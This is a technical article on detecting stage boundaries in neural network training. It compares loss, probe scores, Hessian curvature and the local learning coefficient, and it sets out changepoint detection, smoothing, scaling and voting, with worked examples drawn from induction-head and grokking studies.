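# Combining several training signals to find stage boundaries in neural network training

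## The signals, the boundaries and three ways to combine them

Researchers who study how neural networks learn often divide a training run into stages. A network learns through many small adjustments to its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. Much of the improvement is gradual, but some abilities appear within a short stretch. A transition is a change in what the network computes that happens mostly within a short part of training. To find transitions, researchers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at particular training steps, and measure some number at each one, such as the network's average error. The resulting curve over training is a signal. A stage boundary is the training step at which a method places the end of one stage and the start of the next.

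A transition happens whether or not anyone measures it, but a boundary is the output of a detector, which is a signal plus the rule that turns its curve into boundaries. Two detectors can therefore give different boundaries for the same run. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a small network on regression problems and drew four boundaries from one signal, the local learning coefficient. Measures of the loss's curvature showed only one of the four. A combined detector takes two or more signals and produces a single set of boundaries. It might recover transitions that each signal alone would miss, or it might only average out a useful disagreement between them.

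### Two transitions that researchers can date

Induction heads are the best-studied example in language models. An attention head is a component of a transformer (the architecture behind current language models) that moves information between positions in a text. Suppose a text has mentioned "Marta Kowalski" once and now reaches "Marta" again. An induction head looks back to the token that followed the first "Marta" and raises the probability of "Kowalski". This takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head copies information about the preceding token into each position, and the induction head uses that information to find the token that followed the first "Marta".

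Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed early and over a short period, during which the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text and the training loss showed a bump. Changes to the architecture that shifted the formation of the heads also shifted the improvement. The evidence that the heads cause the improvement is strong for small models but mostly correlational for large ones. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports the same coincidence in a small artificial task, where the loss fell suddenly to near zero as the induction circuit formed.

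The time of this transition differs from run to run. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that, for a minimal version of the task and a modified transformer, the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length. The transition is also gradual. In a language model of about 3 million parameters, Hoogland and colleagues saw the two halves of the circuit form between roughly steps 6,500 and 17,000, so it makes little sense to require a boundary accurate to within a hundred steps. Induction heads are useful for testing detectors because researchers can observe them directly. They feed the network random tokens in which one token occurs twice, and measure how strongly each head attends from the second occurrence back to the first. This lets them time the transition without relying on the signals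 under test.

Grokking is the other standard example. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained networks on small algorithmic datasets and found that some went from chance to perfect performance on unseen examples well after overfitting the training examples. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 with 40 random seeds, and some runs generalised thousands of epochs (passes through the training data) before others. The training loss falls to near zero when the network memorises, so only the loss on held-out examples shows the later generalisation. Held-out loss is also the obvious way to date grokking, but a researcher who uses it to fix the date cannot then include it among the competing signals.

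### Four signals

Loss is the average penalty for wrong predictions. For a language model, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the true next token, averaged over many tokens. Training produces this number anyway, and a held-out version needs only one pass over some extra data per checkpoint, so loss takes far less compute than the other signals. However, it can flatten while other properties of the network still vary. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers with different learning rates and batch sizes. The training loss reached zero in most runs and no longer separated networks that differed in test accuracy.

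To compute a probe score, researchers pick a property, such as whether a determiner agrees with its noun, and train a simple classifier to read that property from the network's internal activations. The score is the classifier's accuracy on examples held back from its training. The computation is modest, since each checkpoint needs only a pass over some labelled sentences and a small classifier for each layer of interest. *The Ignition Index* (2026), which uses probing tasks to follow language models through training, used 200 sentences per task. The main difficulty is that somebody has to choose the property and label the examples beforehand, so a probe is of little help with transitions that nobody anticipated. A high score also shows only that the information is present in the activations, and the network may not use it.

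Curvature statistics summarise the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of weights. For a model with 3 million weights, this matrix has 9 trillion entries, so in practice nobody writes it out in full. The usual summaries are its trace, which is the sum of the curvature over all directions, and its largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. Software can estimate both by multiplying the Hessian by a series of vectors, and each product takes a few times as much computation as an ordinary gradient. Hoogland and colleagues did this on a batch of 1,024 samples. These estimates still take much more computation than reading off the loss, and *Leap+Verify* (2026), a paper on speeding up training by predicting future weights, cites the computation needed for Hessians as a drawback of earlier ways of detecting phases.

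The local learning coefficient (LLC) needs more explanation. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many different weight settings give the same function. Take weights w* at a local minimum of the loss, and consider all nearby weights whose loss is higher by less than a small tolerance ε. Call the volume of that set V(ε). As the tolerance shrinks the volume shrinks too, and the LLC is the exponent λ in

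V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

where c is a constant. (The full law has an extra logarithmic factor in some cases, which leaves λ unchanged.) A low λ means that the volume shrinks slowly, so there are many ways to change the weights without raising the loss much. The usual word for this is degeneracy.

Examples with two weights show how the LLC, λ, differs from curvature. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the low-loss set is a disc whose area is proportional to the loss tolerance ε, so λ = 1. For w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ the exponent is 1/2, and for w₁²w₂⁴ it is 1/4. Reducing the tolerance by a factor of 100 shrinks the three areas by factors of 100, 10 and about 3. The Hessian at the minimum is zero for the last two losses, so no curvature statistic there can distinguish them. Conversely, multiplying w₁² + w₂² by ten multiplies its Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalue by ten but leaves the LLC at 1. A bowl that is quadratic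 in all d weights has λ = d/2, which is why people sometimes read the LLC as half the number of weights that matter.

Nobody can measure such volumes directly in millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues therefore estimate the LLC from how much the loss rises when one wanders a little way from the checkpoint:

estimated λ = n · β · (average loss of nearby sampled weights − loss at the checkpoint)

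Here n is the number of training examples and β is a setting that defaults to 1/log n. The weights are sampled from a probability distribution that favours low loss and, through another setting, closeness to the checkpoint. The quadratic bowl shows why the formula multiplies by n·β. Without the pull towards the checkpoint, each of the d directions adds an average of 1/(2nβ) to the loss, so the formula gives d/2, the correct value. A quartic direction adds 1/(4nβ) and so contributes 1/4, which is also correct.

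A program draws the samples by starting at the checkpoint and taking many small steps. Each step follows the gradient on a small batch of data, with an added pull back towards the checkpoint and random noise. One step takes about as much compute as a step of ordinary training, but the estimate needs many of them. Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 separate chains of 200 steps, or 4,000 steps per checkpoint, and covering one run of their 3-million-parameter language model took around 200 hours on a single A100 GPU. With fewer chains, further runs took about 2 TPU hours each. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), which proposes a rival measure of local volume, lists as a drawback that these samplers need many epochs to settle.

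Lau and colleagues obtained accurate LLC estimates in deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where theory supplies the true value. For ordinary networks the true value is unknown, so they rely on comparing estimates made under the same settings. Tracking the LLC through training goes further beyond the theory, because the definition assumes a local minimum and a checkpoint in the middle of training is usually not at one. Hoogland and colleagues still got stable estimates when the pull towards the checkpoint was strong enough, but they leave the explanation as an open problem. If the pull is too weak, a sampling chain can escape to weights with lower loss than the checkpoint, and the estimate can then be negative. Settings that work at the end of training can also fail earlier in the same run. A jump in an LLC curve may therefore come from the sampler rather than the network,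 in which case it is not evidence of a stage boundary.

### From a curve to a boundary

The standard way to turn a curve into boundaries is changepoint detection, a family of statistical methods for finding when a series changes behaviour. The simplest version fits a constant to each segment, sums the squared errors, and adds a fixed penalty for every boundary. It then chooses the set of boundaries with the lowest total.

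Suppose that eight checkpoints give the values 5, 6, 5, 6, 2, 1, 2, 1. Fitting one constant to all eight gives a squared error of 34. A boundary after the fourth value reduces the error to 2, and a second boundary would reduce it by only about 0.33 more. With a penalty of 3 per boundary, the totals are 34 for no boundary, 5 for one and about 7.7 for two, so the method returns one. With a penalty of 0.2, the lowest total comes from putting a boundary between every pair of neighbours, and with any penalty above 32 the method returns no boundary. Truong, Oudre and Vayatis (2018), in *Selective review of offline change point detection methods*, explain that in general too small a penalty makes the method detect changepoints in noise, while too large a one leaves only the biggest changes or none.

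Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2012), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, list two common penalties per boundary, 2p and p·log n, where n is now the length of the series and p is the number of parameters that a boundary adds. Both suit a cost on the likelihood scale, so squared errors must first be divided by the variance of the noise. On a training run researchers have to estimate that variance, and it may well differ between early and late training. Finding the best boundaries for a given penalty is less of a problem. A quick method called binary segmentation finds the best single split, then splits each part again, but it can miss the best overall division. PELT, the algorithm of Killick and colleagues, always finds that division, and with a few hundred checkpoints it is fast enough that there is little reason to use binary segmentation instead.

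Researchers already use these tools on language models. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) looks for changepoints in the gap between a model's log-perplexity (a measure of surprise) on bad sentences and on good ones. *The Ignition Index* applies PELT to a statistic from its probing tasks at 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models, a family of openly available language models. PELT found one boundary in the model with 410 million parameters, at step 256, where the statistic's mean rose from about 40 to 66. It found none in the model with 1.4 billion parameters. The paper puts the formation of induction heads near step 2,000. Neither result is necessarily an error, since the statistic may follow some other change. But the checkpoints around the induction transition are at steps 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000, so no rule could date the transition more precisely than that spacing allows.

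Fitting a constant to each segment can place a boundary where nothing abrupt has happened, which matters because many training curves slope steadily. For example, splitting a straight ramp in the middle removes about three quarters of its squared error. Hoogland and colleagues used a different rule, placing their boundaries where the smoothed LLC curve levels off.

### Three routes from several signals to one set of boundaries

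In voting, the researcher segments each signal separately and combines only the resulting boundaries, accepting a boundary where enough detectors agree. This requires a tolerance window, the maximum distance between two boundaries that count as the same, and a quorum, the minimum number of detectors that must agree. Each signal keeps its own scale and penalty, but a plain vote ignores how large each change was.

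Joint segmentation stacks the signals, so that each checkpoint has a list of numbers, and runs a changepoint method once on the stack. The squared errors add up across signals. If a boundary would save 4 units of error in each of four signals and the penalty is 10, the saving is too small in any one signal, but the total of 16 is enough to justify the boundary. Noise also adds up across signals, and a signal with large numerical values can dominate the total error.

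A hidden Markov model treats training as a sequence of unobserved states. Each state has its own typical values for all the signals and its own probabilities of changing to another state. A boundary falls where the most likely state changes. Hu and colleagues fitted such a model jointly to 14 metrics from many runs of the same task. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) applies their method to language models and selects five states. Both studies' metrics are summaries of the weights, such as norms and singular values, so neither study combined loss, curvature, probe scores and the LLC.

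For all three ways of combining the signals, the question is whether the combined detector recovers more known transitions than the best single signal when both produce false boundaries at the same rate. In training runs with known transitions, a transition counts as recovered if a boundary lies within a fixed tolerance window around it, and a boundary counts as false if it lies within no such window.

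The comparison needs the condition on false boundaries because it is easy to recover more transitions by lowering a penalty or pooling the boundaries of four detectors. The pool recovers at least as many transitions as the best of the four, but if each detector gives one false boundary per run, all in different places, the pool has four. The best single signal also has to be chosen on runs not used for scoring, or luck will inflate its score. Even an inflated score may leave plenty of room for improvement. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026) tested alarms for known declines in self-supervised networks, which learn without labels. The best pairings of one signal with one alarm rule, picked after seeing the results, were on time in only 9 of 26 cases.

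The false boundaries are harder to count than the recovered transitions, because a boundary may mark a real change that nobody has identified yet. For example, Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change during the last stage of their language model's training, but they do not claim that there was none.

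## Choosing the signals and putting them on a common scale

A combined detector can detect a transition only if at least one of its signals changes when the transition happens. The loss may stay flat while the network changes. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, studied small transformers on algorithmic tasks, where a long plateau in performance often comes before a sudden improvement. During the plateau, the networks often learned a partial solution, their outputs became repetitive, and their internal representations of different tokens became nearly parallel. A detector that used only the loss would mark the sudden improvement but miss these earlier changes.

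### Three signals on the same training run

*The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used two methods to find training stages, one working in the space of weights and the other in the space of functions the network can compute. The later journal version, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2025), takes its boundaries from the LLC alone and compares them with the loss and the curvature.

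It covers two transformers. The language model has two layers and trained for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens of text. The regression model has about 52,000 weights and trained for 500,000 steps. Each input to the regression model is a list of up to eight noisy points from a randomly chosen linear function, and the model predicts the value at each point from the points before it. To do this well, it must infer the function from those earlier points, which is a simple form of in-context learning.

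To find boundaries, Hoogland and colleagues smooth the LLC curve by fitting a Gaussian process, a statistical model that draws a flexible curve through noisy points. They then compute the slope of the smoothed curve against the logarithm of the training step, because the LLC changes more slowly as training goes on. They place a boundary wherever this slope is zero. Sometimes the curve flattens and then continues in the same direction, so the slope gets close to zero without reaching it. They then accept a slope within a chosen tolerance of zero, but only where the curve is locally flattest, since otherwise several neighbouring checkpoints would count as boundaries. They note that the result depends on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the choice between step and log step, and the tolerance.

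The rule gave five stages in each model (LM for the language model, LR for linear regression):

| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What changed in the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Learned which token tends to follow which |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Began to use token positions and learned common short sequences |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | First half of the induction circuit began to form |
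| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads formed |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing identified |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Learned the best prediction that ignores the examples |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learned to use the examples |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Got worse on unusually large inputs, and many weights in the final normalisation layer shrank to zero |
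| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The same shrinkage spread to earlier layers |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | Nothing identified |

The stages were mostly repeatable. With five random seeds, the first four language-model stages appeared every time, although LM5 split further in three runs. All five regression runs gave the same five stages. At step 900, a one-layer language model went through the same changes in behaviour as the two-layer model, but this was its second LLC boundary. Its LLC fell between steps 400 and 900, for reasons that Hoogland and colleagues did not investigate closely.

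The regression model's loss clearly shows the first two LLC boundaries, at steps 1,000 and 40,000. In the language model, the boundaries are harder to see in the loss. Hoogland and colleagues computed curvature statistics for the regression model, and these showed only one of its four boundaries. Curvature rose with the LLC at first, began to fall around step 20,000 while the LLC was still rising, and turned upwards again around step 120,000, close to the LLC boundary at 126,000. If that is the one boundary the curvature shows, then loss and curvature together show three of the four, and only the LLC shows the one at 320,000.

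In this comparison the LLC scores four out of four by definition, because its own boundaries are the reference. If the curvature were the reference, the LLC would have missed the turn at step 20,000, and other measurements suggest that something happened around then. At about step 23,000 the regression model stopped getting better at using the later examples in its input, and it also finished recovering from an earlier loss of accuracy on moderately unusual inputs. The LLC curve may reflect part of this, since it began to rise more slowly in the second half of LR2, when the network's input embedding started to lose one of its dimensions. The zero-slope rule places no boundary there because the curve was still rising, but a different rule might have placed one.

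The LLC boundaries have some independent support. Removing the language model's information about token positions made almost no difference to the loss until the boundary at step 900, then began to raise it. The attention pattern of induction heads appeared during LM4. But Hoogland and colleagues say the stages match changes in the network only roughly, so the Hessian result suggests that the signals respond to different things, but can't be used to estimate the share of real transitions that curvature misses.

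### Which signals to include

Each of the four signals discussed so far is computed from a single checkpoint. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, argue that some changes can be seen only by comparing two points in training. They trained two identical copies of an image classifier on the same data in the same order, made a very small change to one copy's weights at some point, and compared the copies later. With VGG-16, the copies ended up in separate low-loss regions only if the change came before about iteration 2,500. With ResNet-20, the cutoff was between iterations 100 and 500.

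Repeating this experiment from many starting points would take a lot of training. But Zhou and colleagues found matching timing in a single run by measuring how much the network's tangent kernel (which describes how a small change in the weights would alter the outputs) differed between pairs of checkpoints. A researcher could get one value per checkpoint by comparing each checkpoint with the one a fixed number of steps earlier. This signal may partly duplicate others already in the set, since Zhou and colleagues' survey of earlier work lists several single-checkpoint measures, including the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, that also change their behaviour early in training.

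Duplication matters because most ways of combining signals treat each one as separate evidence. The trace and the largest eigenvalue both depend mainly on the directions of greatest curvature, so including both in a vote counts curvature twice. The same concern applies to the 14 summaries of the weights that Hu and colleagues used in their hidden Markov model. A signal that responds to none of the transitions of interest adds noise and false boundaries. A sensible starting set is held-out loss, one curvature statistic, the LLC if there is enough compute, and a probe for each expected transition. The evidence for including both curvature and the LLC comes largely from one small regression model.

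### Checkpoints and the time axis

Before combining signals, researchers need all of them at the same checkpoints. It is safer to reduce every signal to the coarsest set of checkpoints than to interpolate, even though this loses some precision in the signals that take less compute. The LLC takes the most compute, so researchers may measure it less often and fill the gaps with straight lines, which makes a few measurements look like many. Suppose the LLC is available every 1,000 steps and the loss every 100. If one LLC value is too high by one unit, interpolation spreads the error over 19 checkpoints in the shape of a triangle, and the sum of squared deviations grows from 1 to 6.7. In a changepoint method that assumes independent noise at every checkpoint, this counts as much stronger evidence of a change. Interpolation also puts a corner at every measured point, which can cause false detections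 if the method looks for changes in slope.

Checkpoint spacing also determines which boundaries can be found. For the regression model, Hoogland and colleagues saved 100 evenly spaced checkpoints and another 90 spaced logarithmically. The evenly spaced ones are 5,000 steps apart, so finding the boundary at step 1,000 required the logarithmically spaced ones.

A changepoint method that fits a constant to each segment uses only the order of the checkpoints, so their spacing effectively sets its time axis. If 100 checkpoints are spread evenly over the language model's 50,000 steps, only one falls before step 900 and 66 fall after step 17,000. With logarithmic spacing from step 100 onwards, about 35 fall before step 900 and 17 after step 17,000. A method that needs several checkpoints in each segment could therefore find the boundary at step 900 with logarithmic spacing but not with even spacing.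 Late in training, however, logarithmically spaced checkpoints are so far apart that a short change can fall between two of them.

The choice of axis changes the values that a slope-based rule uses, because the slope against log step equals the ordinary slope multiplied by the step number. A signal that rises by one unit per 1,000 steps therefore has a log slope of 1 at step 1,000 and 40 at step 40,000. If the rule treats slopes below a fixed tolerance as flat, a slow drift late in training can count as flat on the ordinary axis but not on the log axis. The clear peaks and troughs of a curve stay at the same steps, because a slope of zero is zero on both axes.

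Researchers who compare several runs also have to choose between counting training steps and counting tokens. Within a run that has a fixed batch size and context length, the two differ only by a constant factor. Across runs the choice can reverse a conclusion. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained language models with many batch sizes and context lengths and fitted a formula for the number of steps U at which induction heads emerge:

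U ≈ e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

Here B is the batch size and C the context length in tokens. With a context of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives the heads emerging after about 2,800 steps for a batch size of 16 and about 780 for a batch size of 512. Each step with the larger batch uses 32 times as many tokens, so the heads emerge after about 46 million tokens with the smaller batch and about 407 million with the larger one. A tolerance window chosen on one set of runs may therefore be far too wide or too narrow on another.

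### Smoothing and trends

Smoothing removes noise, but it also blurs real changes and can merge two that are close together. LM3 is easy to lose this way because it is short and its LLC falls only slightly. If the LLC follows a straight line within each stage, a moving average over more than about 3,550 training steps produces a curve that no longer falls anywhere around LM3. The zero-slope rule then misses the boundaries at 6,500 and 8,500 steps, and a tolerance for nearly flat slopes could restore at most one of them. Too little smoothing produces false boundaries, because every wiggle in a noisy curve has a point of zero slope. Hoogland and colleagues note that LM5 might divide further, but they draw no conclusion because the LLC estimates are noisy so late in training.

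The moving average should also be centred on the checkpoint. Averaging over only the preceding checkpoints, which is common in plots that update during training, delays an abrupt change by about half the width of the averaging window. If a researcher smooths the loss this way but not the probe scores, the loss will appear to change later than the probe scores.

Smoothing a curve before running a changepoint method on it can produce false boundaries. These methods often estimate the noise variance from the differences between neighbouring checkpoints. In a ten-point moving average, neighbours share nine of their ten values, so they differ very little. If the original noise was independent from one checkpoint to the next, smoothing reduces its variance by a factor of 10 but reduces the estimate by a factor of 100. The method then uses a tenth of the smoothed curve's actual noise variance and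 finds boundaries in slow random drifts. Smoothing makes sense for rules that use slopes, which are very sensitive to noise, but a changepoint method already averages over each segment and works better on the unsmoothed values.

Subtracting a straight line from a signal to stop a steady slope from producing boundaries can distort a curve that had no trend. For example, if a signal is 0 for the first half of a run and 1 for the second, the best-fitting line slopes upwards. Subtracting it leaves a curve that falls from 0.25 to −0.5, jumps to 0.5, and then falls to −0.25. The jump remains, but both flat halves now decline steadily, and a sensitive method may divide them further.

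Subtracting a more flexible trend can remove most of the transition itself. The induction circuit in the language model took about 10,500 steps to form, roughly a fifth of the run, and a trend line that can bend over that length will follow the change. Taking the difference between each checkpoint and the previous one turns a steady slope into a constant, but it also turns a lasting jump into a single spike and doubles the variance of independent noise. For the loss, I expect that fitting a straight line to each segment, instead of a constant, would do the least damage, because the changepoint method then estimates the trend and the boundaries together.

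Some abrupt changes come from the training schedule. Zhou and colleagues cut the learning rate (the size of each weight update) to a tenth of its value at epochs 80 and 120. Such cuts can change several signals at once, so researchers should list them beforehand and be suspicious of boundaries near them. The regression model's learning rate rose for the first half of training and fell for the second, but the turning point at step 250,000 is well inside LR4, away from any LLC boundary. The language model's learning rate was constant.

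### Scale and noise

An LLC of 150 and a loss of 2 are in different units, so any method that adds errors across signals needs to rescale them first. The usual approach is to subtract each signal's mean over the run and divide by its standard deviation. This works badly for a signal that is only noise, such as a probe that stays at chance throughout, because standardising expands the noise until its standard deviation is 1. That is half the height of a clean jump halfway through a run, which standardising gives a height of 2.

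Standardising is also sensitive to single extreme values. In a curve of 500 checkpoints with a standard deviation of 1, one spike of height 50 raises the standard deviation to about 2.4, so every other change in the standardised signal shrinks by more than half. Using the median and the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the values) avoids this problem.

The alternative is to divide each signal by its noise level, so that a change of 5 means five times the typical random error in every signal. This fits changepoint methods better and keeps a useless probe from looking important, but it gives great weight to very precise signals. During LR4 the regression model's LLC fell by 44.1, about a quarter of its earlier rise, while the loss fell by 0.05, about 2% of its total fall. Repeated LLC estimates with different random seeds had an average standard deviation of 4.2, so the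 LLC changed by about 10 noise units. If the noise in the loss was below about 0.005, the loss changed by more noise units than the LLC did, and its small late improvement, spread over almost 200,000 steps, would count for more than the large fall in the LLC.

Hoogland and colleagues reset the random number generator to the same seed before each LLC estimate, so every estimate used the same sequence of random noise and data batches. This makes the curve smoother without changing its overall shape, but it also means that differences between neighbouring checkpoints understate the error in each estimate. Part of that error may be the same at all checkpoints, in which case it does not affect boundaries within one run. A researcher can check this by repeating the whole curve with a few other seeds and seeing whether the boundaries move.

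Noise can also change during training. For a probe tested on 200 independent sentences, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points at 50% accuracy and 1.5 points at 95%. The probe's curve therefore becomes less noisy as the probe improves, and a method that looks for changes in variance may report a boundary just because of this. Dividing each signal by its noise level equalises the noise without changing the signal's timing. Smoothing some signals more than others can also equalise it, but blurs them by different amounts. If one signal is four times as noisy as another, it has to be averaged over 16 checkpoints to reach the same noise level. At 100 steps per checkpoint, that is 1,600 steps, most of the length of LM3.

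Three amounts of smoothing, two time axes, two ways of scaling and two ways of handling trends give 24 versions of each signal. Researchers should choose among these versions, and choose the best single signal, using runs that are not used for scoring. They should also tune the best single signal as thoroughly as the combined detector.

### Which part of a change a boundary marks

Even with well-prepared signals, two detectors can disagree because their rules mark different parts of the same change. Suppose that in a run of 12,000 steps a signal is 0 until step 4,000, rises smoothly, and stays at 1 from step 8,000 onwards. During the rise its value is 3u² − 2u³, where u = (step − 4,000) / 4,000, which gives a symmetric S-shape. There is no noise and only one event. Common rules give these boundaries:

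| Rule | Boundary (step) |
|---|---|
| Edges of the flat stretches | 4,000 and 8,000 |
| The same, counting slopes below 10% of the steepest as flat | 4,100 and 7,900 |
| Corners of the best fit with three joined straight lines, the outer two held at 0 and 1 | 4,500 and 7,500 |
| Signal reaches 10% of its final value | 4,780 |
| Best split into two constant segments | 6,000 |
| Steepest slope against step | 6,000 |
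| Steepest slope against log step | 6,310 |
| Signal reaches 90% of its final value | 7,220 |

Compared with the boundary from a mean-shift rule, the first boundary from a plateau rule is 2,000 steps earlier, and the one from a 90% threshold is more than 1,200 steps later. A log step axis moves the steepest point later because it multiplies each slope by the step number. If the penalty is low enough for the mean-shift method to use three constant segments, two boundaries at about 5,340 and 6,660 replace the one at 6,000.

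The rules also define a stage differently. The zero-slope rule of Hoogland and colleagues treats a stage as a period of change and places boundaries at the flat points between changes. A mean-shift rule treats a stage as a quiet period and places boundaries in the middle of the changes. In the language model, the attention pattern of induction heads appeared during LM4, between steps 8,500 and 17,000. If that rise were symmetric and filled the whole stage, a mean-shift rule would put a boundary near step 12,750, which is 4,250 steps from the LLC boundary on either side. A vote would count this as disagreement, although both detectors had responded to the same event. Widening the tolerance window to 4,250 steps would only mask the difference in definitions, and it would also merge the boundaries at 6,500 and 8,500, which are 2,000 steps apart.

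It is better to make every detector report the same part of the change. Aoyama and colleagues did this for induction heads across many training runs. They measured the characteristic attention pattern at each checkpoint, fitted joined straight lines to the measurements, and took the first corner as the point of emergence. A single rise needs only three lines, one for the level before, one for the rise and one for the level after. The two corners mark the start and end of the rise, and the point halfway between them can be used as the middle. In the example above, that midpoint is 6,000, which matches the mean-shift rule and the midpoint of the two plateau boundaries. For a lopsided rise, the midpoints would differ somewhat, but usually by less than the original boundaries.

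The fit returns a first corner for any curve, even one that never rises, so the researcher has to check first that there is a change to date. When Aoyama and colleagues compared emergence points, they left out the configurations in which no induction heads formed. Three lines also cannot describe a curve with several rises and falls, such as the LLC over a whole run, so the researcher has to fit only the part around one event. The spacing of the checkpoints also limits how precise the date can be. Aoyama and colleagues saved 30 checkpoints per run, one every 10 million tokens from 10 to 100 million, then one every 100 million. A corner near 400 million tokens therefore depends on few measurements, although their estimates were fairly stable when they repeated six configurations with two more random seeds.

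Applying the same rule to every signal doesn't remove timing differences caused by how the signals are defined. Aoyama and colleagues also tested how well their models completed a repeated sequence. Accuracy on this task improved slightly later than the average rank of the correct token among all the model's predictions. A model that moves the correct token from last place, 50,257th, to second has learned a great deal, but its accuracy is still zero. Because accuracy counts a prediction only when the correct token ranks first, it can make a gradual change appear later than it happened, whichever rule the researcher applies. Graded measures such as rank or probability are therefore better for timing when they are available. If two graded signals still change at different times under the same rule, the gap is more likely to be a real lag.

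## Voting over the boundaries found in each signal

Voting lets the researcher see which signals support each accepted boundary. Before the vote, the researcher should set all the detectors to mark the same part of a change.

### From several lists of boundaries to one

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run a changepoint method on each signal separately.
2. Pool the boundaries and group those that lie within the tolerance window of each other.
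3. Count the different signals in each group. A signal with two boundaries in the same group counts once.
4. Keep the groups that reach the quorum.
5. Replace each remaining group with one boundary, usually at its mean or median.

Published versions differ in how they choose the final position. *Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla* (Besbes, Mierzwinski et al., 2026) uses the average position. *LLM-Augmented Changepoint Detection* (Lukassen, Weisser et al., 2026) weights the average by a confidence score for each boundary. *SCAN* (Prabashwara, Menéndez et al., 2026) uses the position reported by the most detectors, which works only if several detectors report exactly the same one. The median is a good default because one badly placed boundary hardly moves it. For boundaries at steps 8,400, 8,500 and 9,300, the median is 8,500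 and the mean is about 8,730. The mean can also fall at a step where no signal changed.

Grouping can merge two separate transitions. A common method, single linkage, sorts the pooled boundaries and joins neighbours that lie within the tolerance of each other. Suppose a run has transitions at steps 6,500 and 8,500, and the tolerance is 900 steps. The LLC gives boundaries at those steps, and the loss gives 6,900 and 8,700. Single linkage forms two groups with means of 6,700 and 8,600, both within 200 steps of a transition. If a curvature statistic then adds a false boundary at 7,600, the gaps between neighbours become 400, 700, 900 and 200 steps, so all five boundaries form a single group. Its mean is 7,640, which is 860 steps from the nearer transition.

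In *Using Spacing to Detect Multi-Modality*, Kreider (2026) uses a vote over changepoint detectors to look for separate clusters in data, and notes that single linkage can chain in this way. The algorithm keeps a merged boundary only if at least half of the detectors have a boundary of their own within the tolerance. This check can remove a boundary produced by a long chain, but it would keep the one at 7,640 because all three signals have a boundary within 900 steps of it.

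Complete linkage, a safer method, merges the closest boundaries first and limits the width of the whole group. With a limit of 900 steps, the boundary at 7,600 cannot join either pair, because the group would then span 1,100 steps. It stays in a group of one, which is below the quorum of two, so the vote again gives 6,700 and 8,600.

Prabashwara and colleagues state conditions under which their vote finds the right number of changes, if there is enough data. The tolerance must be at least twice the largest error in a detector's boundaries and less than half the smallest gap between true changes. For transitions 2,000 steps apart, the tolerance must therefore be below 1,000 steps and the errors below 500. The result also assumes that each detector is reliable by itself when it has enough data, which rules out stray boundaries like the one at 7,600.

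If the tolerance is too narrow, the vote counts detections of the same change as separate. Kreider applied the vote to the thickness of 485 Mexican stamps, sorted by size. Seven of twelve detectors responded near the same place, but their boundaries were not consistently within 10 points of each other, so the vote did not identify a change there. For training runs, a tolerance proportional to the step number may work better than a fixed one, because later changes tend to take longer. A tolerance of 10% is 90 steps at step 900 and 32,000 at step 320,000.

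### When a vote beats the best signal

The figures in this section are calculated from simple assumptions, not measured in training runs. A run is divided into windows as wide as the tolerance. In a window without a transition, each of four signals has a 0.10 chance of giving a false boundary. In a window with a transition, the signals have chances of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25 of giving a boundary. All errors are independent.

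With a quorum of two, the vote misses a transition if none of the signals gives a boundary or only one does. The chance that none does is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or about 0.02, and the chance that exactly one does is about 0.21. The vote therefore finds 0.77 of transitions. The same calculation for the other quorums gives:

| Detector | Transitions found | False-boundary rate per quiet window |
|---|---|---|
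| Quorum of one | 0.98 | 0.34 |
| Quorum of two | 0.77 | 0.052 |
| Quorum of three | 0.34 | 0.004 |
| All four signals | 0.06 | 0.0001 |
| Best signal alone | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Best signal alone, stricter threshold | 0.83 | 0.052 |

The vote with a quorum of two has about half the false boundaries of the best signal, so a fair comparison requires a stricter threshold for the best signal. The last row makes this comparison with a standard model, in which each signal has a normally distributed test statistic with a standard deviation of 1, and the detector reports a boundary when the statistic exceeds a threshold. The statistic averages 0 in quiet windows and more at transitions. For the best signal, an average of 2.56 at transitions and a threshold of 1.28 give the original detection rate of 0.90 and false-boundary rate of 0.10. Raising the threshold to 1.62 lowers these rates to 0.83 and 0.052,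 so the best signal alone still beats the vote.

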